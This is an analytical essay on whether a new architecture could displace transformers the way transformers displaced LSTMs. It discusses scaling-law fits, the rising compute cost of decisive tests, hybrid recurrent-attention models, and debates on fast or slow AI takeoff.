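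The essay is an openly imaginary history, meant for teaching, that makes the transformer look less like an isolated leap. One of its intermediate steps, the MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, and Gwern had argued in the 2021 debate that such designs came from removing parts of transformers. The essay also says that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. The essay therefore gives little idea of how long a second team would have needed.

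A recollection by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly supports Gwern's argument. He said in an interview that OpenAI was already exploring how far next-word prediction could go, but the recurrent networks it was using weren't good enough. That would mean OpenAI wanted to scale up before the transformer, and the available architecture was holding it back. But he was recalling this years later, and the best-known LSTM from that work had fewer than 100 million parameters.

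In another interview, Sutskever said that attention was only part of the transformer's contribution. The transformer also removed the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks, so it trained faster on GPUs. That made it easier to train larger models, which tend to do better. Convolutional networks had the same speed advantage, so OpenAI could have tried them instead if speed was most of what it needed.

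All this makes a delay more likely than a lasting stall. Plain LSTMs would have been a poor basis for GPT-3, but researchers had strong reasons to look for something better and most of the parts needed to build it.

### Why larger gains are harder to miss

If the gain from a new method grows with compute, discovering it later brings a bigger jump. Forethought's August 2026 notes give the example of an algorithm worth 3x today that might be worth 100x at a future compute budget. But the bigger gain also makes the method easier to discover, which shortens the delay and so limits the jump.

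Researchers compare a new design with an established one that people have spent years tuning, so a small gain can easily disappear. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation of it would then obviously beat the LSTM, because it might be 100x better, compared with 1,000x for a good one.

The fits by Gundlach and colleagues can illustrate the argument at smaller scales. Suppose a team builds a 2017-style transformer so badly that it wastes nine tenths of its compute:

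| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Gain from a good transformer | Gain from the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7x | 0.7x |
| 10¹⁷ | 13x | 1.3x |
| 10¹⁹ | 40x | 4x |
| 10²² | 220x | 22x |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team would conclude that LSTMs are better and abandon the design. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about what the larger language models of 2017 used, the same flawed design would already be a fourfold improvement over LSTMs.

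Something similar happened with how developers divided compute between model size and data. Most followed Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice until DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it soon after it began to matter. He adds that the tests needed to find it were expensive, which could also explain the delay.

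Forethought's argument assumes that somebody keeps running larger experiments. In Gwern's scenario, disappointing results from a recurrent GPT-3 would have removed the reason to run them, and a team working at 10¹⁶ FLOP could have kept overlooking the transformer. But compute was getting cheaper, and other areas, such as game playing, were using more of it, so many groups would soon have been able to run experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

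The argument matters for policy. The *AI 2040* proposal would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because the extra compute would keep making new improvements easy to notice.

The implications for takeoff are less clear. In one scenario, AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. Forethought points out that past progress in algorithms is a poor guide to this scenario, since much of it relied on growing compute. That would suggest a slower takeoff. But much larger budgets might also allow improvements unlike any found so far, which could make takeoff faster.

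### Byrnes's argument from the next paradigm

Other writers have used the transformer as a precedent for a bigger change, in which something quite different replaces today's language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates when that might happen using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Transformers have lasted nine years, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary idea would be nine more.

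The rule gives a probability of $9/(9+t)$ that the wait exceeds $t$ years, so the chance of a successor within three years is 25%. The method is crude because it uses only one interval, and it does not estimate how large the next change would be.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses the switch to argue that the next change will be sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent and that superintelligence will come instead from a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's. Kaplan and colleagues drew different curves for LSTMs and transformers, which he cites as evidence that the relationship between compute and performance can vary by method. He expects the next method to be very different, so he considers today's curves irrelevant to it.

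He then makes much stronger claims. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level AI of the new kind, based on his views about what the brain computes. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects that another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent, and that this will take two years at most, even if AI does none of the research. He reasons that the method wouldn't learn by imitating human text, so its developers would have to solve most of the hard problems before it could do anything that language models can't.

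The switch to transformers supports only the starting point of this argument. It shows that two architectures can have different scaling curves, but it offers no precedent for a new method that needs very little compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and in the fits it disappears when compute falls to around 10¹³ FLOP. A successor whose advantage also grew with scale would most help companies with huge data centres. Byrnes has to rely on the comparison with the brain to argue for a breakthrough that runs on one GPU.

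He added another argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm after the switch contributed only about 10x, and takes this as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. If that also holds for the next paradigm, most of its efficiency gains would come soon after its discovery, and the takeoff would be abrupt.

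Byrnes associates this idea with Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years if they had the hardware, data and software tools of 2017. Byrnes uses the idea to argue for the kind of takeoff that Christiano thinks is less likely.

Several commenters on the 2026 essay disagreed. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues hadn't covered, which would make the 10x figure too low. Another argued, contrary to the essay, that takeoff should be slower, because if past gains depended so much on growing compute, AI that improves its own software without more chips should soon run out of gains.

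Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to the 2025 essay. He argued that developers will have a weaker version of any new method before they have a complete one, and that they may combine the method with language models, making it part of the existing trend. He also expects the method to work first on a very large cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will have used far more compute to train a system that automates much of AI research. He added that even a simple core idea can take years to develop. Modern language models took many years of research, he wrote, although a 30-page guide could explain how they work.

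The switch to transformers supports Greenblatt on the first point. Attention had been useful in recurrent networks for three years before anyone built a transformer, and the best translation models of early 2018 combined the two architectures. Google Translate still used a hybrid in 2020.

Byrnes doubts that a brain-like method would mix so well with imitation of human text. He argued that someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs played respectably until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt replied that if the comparison held, language models would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new method arrived, and the new method would then take a year or two and vast amounts of compute to beat the best humans.

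Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, because evolution found it step by step, and that AI developers should therefore see gradual improvement as they discover the parts. Someone else replied that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. The transformer is closer to the case of gradual discovery, since its main component had already proved useful in other networks, so it is weak evidence about a method whose developers are copying the brain.

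Smooth performance records are also weaker evidence for gradual change than they seem. In a related discussion, one participant suggested that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones, and that everyone else switches only after a few people have tinkered with them enough to make them slightly better. The best available performance would then rise smoothly even if the underlying method had changed completely.

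## Whether a new architecture could overtake transformers in the same way

The argument that the switch of 2017 could happen again is an analogy:

1. A small team replaced the standard architecture for language within about three years.
2. The conditions that allowed this still exist.
3. Therefore another small team could replace the transformer just as quickly.

The first premise is roughly true, although the team only began replacing LSTMs and other developers did most of the rest. The second is mostly false in 2026. Somebody may well find a better architecture, but proving that it is better would take far more compute than in 2017, and a large developer would probably gain the most from it.

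### What the small team did

Vaswani and colleagues were a team of eight, and the final run for their larger model took only 3.5 days on eight GPUs. But they had already built and tuned many variants. They had also replaced their software, which greatly improved the results.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer mainly on translation, and other people made it the standard architecture for language models. Google researchers built a decoder-only version and used it to generate Wikipedia-style articles. OpenAI then pretrained a model with a similar design, called GPT. The three years in the first premise run from the 2017 paper to GPT-3, and many teams contributed during that time.

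One case also can't show how often architectures change. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms improve through long periods of refinement and rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may depend on another such change. But the period they studied, 2012 to 2023, includes only one change of architecture.

### Who gained from the transformer

A new architecture can overtake an old one without putting any developer ahead of its rivals. Google published the transformer and its code, so competitors could use it immediately. Within about a year, OpenAI, Facebook and ModernMT were using it, while Google Translate adopted half of the design only around 2020.

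OpenAI and Google then traded the lead in language models until GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with ten times as much compute as Google had used for T5. Google had invented the transformer, but that didn't keep it ahead of a rival that was willing to spend more on the architecture.

All eight of the transformer's inventors have left Google at some point, and Noam Shazeer, who proposed its multi-head attention, has left twice. According to an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人*, 2026), he resigned in 2021, unhappy that Google would not approve the release of a chatbot called Meena. Google brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal and made him co-leader of its Gemini models, which drew level with ChatGPT on several tests. In June 2026 he announced that he was moving to OpenAI (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief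 Noam Shazeer*, 2026), where he is in charge of architecture research.

So Google, which invented the transformer, later had to catch up with a company that had adopted it. A developer that found a successor today could keep the design secret, which might protect its lead for longer than Google's lasted. But researchers take what they know to their next employer, so the secret might not last many years.

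### The conditions of 2017 and 2026

The transformer spread partly because a decisive test was cheap to run, developers published their results, and everyone used the same benchmarks. It also helped that training budgets had a lot of room to grow and that chips and software were not yet built around one architecture.

The cost of a test has changed the most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe a public platform for comparing new architectures with established ones. A contributor first trains the new design at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fits a scaling law. The contributor then trains a model with a billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, to see whether any gain lasts. The cost depends on how many settings the contributor tries:

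| Test | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger transformer, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1x |
| One model at each of the five budgets | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6x |
| Four to six model sizes at each budget | 6–9 × 10²⁰ | 25–38x |
| One billion-parameter model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 64x |
| Search for good settings for that model | 1.6 × 10²² | 700x |

The second and third rows are calculated from the five budgets. Chips have become much faster since 2017, so a well-funded university group could afford at least the cheaper tests. The bigger difference is that the cheap test was decisive in 2017 because the model it produced set a record, while a billion-parameter model today falls far short of one. The largest training runs take about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 70,000 times as much, so a small team has to argue that its advantage will last at larger scales it can't test.

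Scaling laws partly support that argument. Wang and colleagues' fitted curves predicted loss to within 0.5% for runs up to about ten times larger than those used for the fit. On the simple curve in the first section, a 1% error in loss corresponds to about a 1.2x difference in compute, so predictions this accurate could reveal a twofold gain. But the check covers only one of the six tenfold increases between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

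Publication is now patchy. The teams behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi release models with new architectural features, but Wang and colleagues complain that public reports rarely explain which ideas failed and why. Good academic work can also go unnoticed. In Wang and colleagues' survey of architecture research, academic papers made up about a third of the total but received less than 10% of the citations.

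Shared benchmarks still exist, but they are less conclusive for comparing architectures. In 2017, researchers could compare two translation systems by their BLEU scores on the same sentences. Developers now train on their own data, and a difference in data can hide a difference in architecture. ArchSpace controls for this by giving both designs the same training text, tokenizer and test set. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that comparing losses is then enough, because models that reach the same loss on the same data have the same abilities. However, the GRU that Mishra and colleagues tested matched a transformer on perplexity but not on retrieval, so a successor could match transformers on loss and still perform worse in use.

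Training compute also has less room to grow. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, another 5,000-fold rise like the one between GPT and GPT-3 would take about six years at the ordinary rate of 4.1-fold a year.

The last condition is what the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better in principle. The transformer benefited because, unlike an LSTM, it could keep a GPU busy. Developers have since spent nine years adapting their software to it. The new recurrent designs that compete with it mostly give up the LSTM's step-by-step training, so they run well on the same chips. A design that needed a different kind of chip would have a much harder time getting started than the transformer did.

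### Why a cheap test could miss a successor

An improvement that grows with scale can look small in a cheap experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. The following example uses invented numbers. The transformer's loss falls with an exponent of 0.09 and the challenger's with 0.12, and the two curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP:

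$$L_{\text{transformer}} = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.09}, \qquad L_{\text{challenger}} = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.12}$$

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss above the floor | Challenger's loss above the floor | Challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.51 | 1.74 | 0.3x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.23 | 1.32 | 0.6x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1x |
| 10²² | 0.66 | 0.58 | 3x |
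| 10²⁴ | 0.44 | 0.33 | 10x |
| 10²⁶ | 0.29 | 0.19 | 32x |

The gain is measured from the transformer's budget, and the earlier formula reduces to $(C/10^{20})^{0.25}$. A team that tests only at 10¹⁸ FLOP finds that the challenger needs three times as much compute as the transformer, so the team drops the idea. A team that tests at the three lowest budgets sees the deficit shrink to zero, so it has a reason to continue. A developer training at 10²⁶ FLOP would save 97% of its compute by using the challenger.

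If the curves crossed at 10²³ FLOP instead, the challenger would need 18 times the transformer's compute to match it at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 6 times at 10²⁰. Its inventors would have to persuade a large developer that it would win at a thousand times the scale of those tests, after losing all of them.

The transformer had less of this problem because its fitted curve crosses the LSTM's far below the budgets people were using in 2017. This is one reason not to expect the next switch to be as easy to spot.

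Some smaller changes to the transformer have been hard to judge from small-scale tests. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) found that rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order that works well in large models, did not improve a small one. Forethought cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which filtering the training data helped at small budgets but hurt at large ones.

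The field also took nearly three years to settle where a transformer should apply layer normalisation. The 2017 transformer applied it after each attention or feed-forward step, while later models applied it before. In a 2019 study, normalising before each step worked better in most settings, but the original order worked better for translation with plenty of data. Normalising before each step helps most in deep models, which are expensive to test.

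Lourie and colleagues show that small experiments could have answered the question. They trained more than 1,500 models with 4 to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model, and correctly favoured the later arrangement. They argue that small experiments often mislead because researchers don't tune them enough. Their results showed no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

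This helps small teams, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so eight GPUs could try 256 combinations in less than a day and a half. But Lourie and colleagues compared only two versions of the transformer, and even then the long-range forecast depended on an assumption. When they let each version have its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that the original arrangement would eventually overtake the later one, at sizes larger than they had tested. When they gave both the same floor, the curves predicted that it never would. They conclude that fitted curves are reliable close to the data and unreliable far beyond it. A new architecture might overtake transformers only in that distant range.

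Small tests therefore leave many proposals undecided. *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Chong, 2025) describes a network without attention, with 13 to 18 million parameters, whose perplexity on WikiText-2 is about 10% to 15% worse than that of transformers of the same size. The challenger in the table starts out behind by a similar or larger margin, but a design that never catches up could start out that way too. A steep curve can also be misleading. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) warns that a family of models can seem to improve quickly with scale just because its smallest model is unusually weak.

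All this favours developers with large budgets. A test at 10²² FLOP would take a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run, so a large company could try many unpromising designs at that scale, while an academic group would struggle to afford one test. The large company would also gain more if a design worked. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become tens of thousands of times as efficient for developers with the largest budgets, while for small developers the improvement has been closer to that of hardware. A small team might still invent the next architecture, but it would be less likely to overtake the large developers with it.

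### Why a repeat could be faster

Large developers could act on a convincing result sooner than anyone could in 2017. After GPT, developers took almost two years to reach GPT-3's scale, whereas today the compute is already in place. In the invented example, a developer that confirmed the threefold gain at 10²² FLOP could run one or two larger tests and then use the design in its next big model, where the gain would be 32x. Most of a gain like the one that built up gradually after 2017 would then arrive in a single generation of models.

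Developers also have the compute to look for such a design. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers now spend more on experiments than on a model's final training run. OpenAI has put one of the transformer's inventors in charge of architecture research, which suggests that it thinks the search is worthwhile.

AI agents could also speed up the search. Trying hundreds of settings for a new design takes a lot of routine work, which is one reason few researchers do it. Lourie and colleagues used AI coding assistants to help set up and run some of their experiments. If agents did more of this work, a good design would be less likely to fail for lack of tuning. But agents don't reduce the compute each experiment needs, so they help most where compute is plentiful. Researchers can also use them to improve the transformer.

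### Why it could be slower or smaller

The LSTM of 2017 was easier to beat than the transformer is now. Much of the transformer's early lead in translation came from better training techniques, which also improved recurrent networks when researchers applied them. A new architecture today has to beat a design that many companies have tuned for years.

Tuning also favors designs that resemble the transformer. Wang and colleagues let contributors reuse the baseline's settings if the new architecture is similar enough, which requires one training run at each budget. A very different architecture needs its own search, which takes 64 to 96 runs per budget with their example grid of 16 combinations for each of four to six model sizes. A cautious research group will therefore tend to try small changes first, even if a larger one might be worth more.

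Slight improvements over transformers haven't been enough to displace them so far. xLSTM beat comparable transformers on loss, yet the leading developers didn't abandon attention for it. Startups are trying more radical ideas. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, CEO of Pathway, about the company's work on models that reason in internal vectors instead of words and learn from experience. She has a commercial interest in the idea, and an interview can't show how such a model would compare with a transformer at the same training compute.

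Developers have instead adopted hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Wang and colleagues describe hybrid architectures as a mainstream choice and use Qwen3.5 as one of their two baselines. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers replace full attention with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of recurrent layer that has a fixed-size memory and can train in parallel. The fourth keeps full attention, so for a long text the model stores only about a quarter as many keys and values as a pure transformer would.

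The advantage of hybrids over transformers seems to stay mostly constant with scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid of the two at sizes from 60 to 760 million parameters. The hybrid needed less data and compute than the transformer, but the scaling exponents of the three were statistically indistinguishable. If that holds at larger scales, the hybrid's advantage won't grow the way the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

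*Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids beat pure attention across its fitted curves. Its hybrids combine full attention with linear attention, another design with a fixed-size memory. Models with seven linear layers for each full-attention layer did well at high compute budgets. The larger of the two models built on these results uses that ratio, and the smaller uses four to one. This suggests that the best share of full attention may fall as models grow, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured difference in exponents.

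Developers don't have to train a hybrid from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a trained transformer by replacing some of its attention layers with linear attention and then training it further to recover its performance. Choosing which attention layers to keep is difficult because a 32-layer model that keeps eight has about 10.5 million possible combinations. Conversion makes a new kind of layer easier to adopt, so a useful one could spread quickly. It also lets a company that is behind catch up using the models it already has, which makes it less likely that one developer will pull far ahead of the others.

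Attention may be hard to remove completely. Hybrids keep some full attention because purely linear models can be worse at retrieval, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves a theoretical limit on a task in which a model must apply a series of functions, each to the previous one's result. Even exponentially more linear layers than full-attention layers brought only a marginal gain. The proof covers one artificial task, but it fits the retrieval results, and both suggest that a successor would need a new way to do what the remaining attention layers do.
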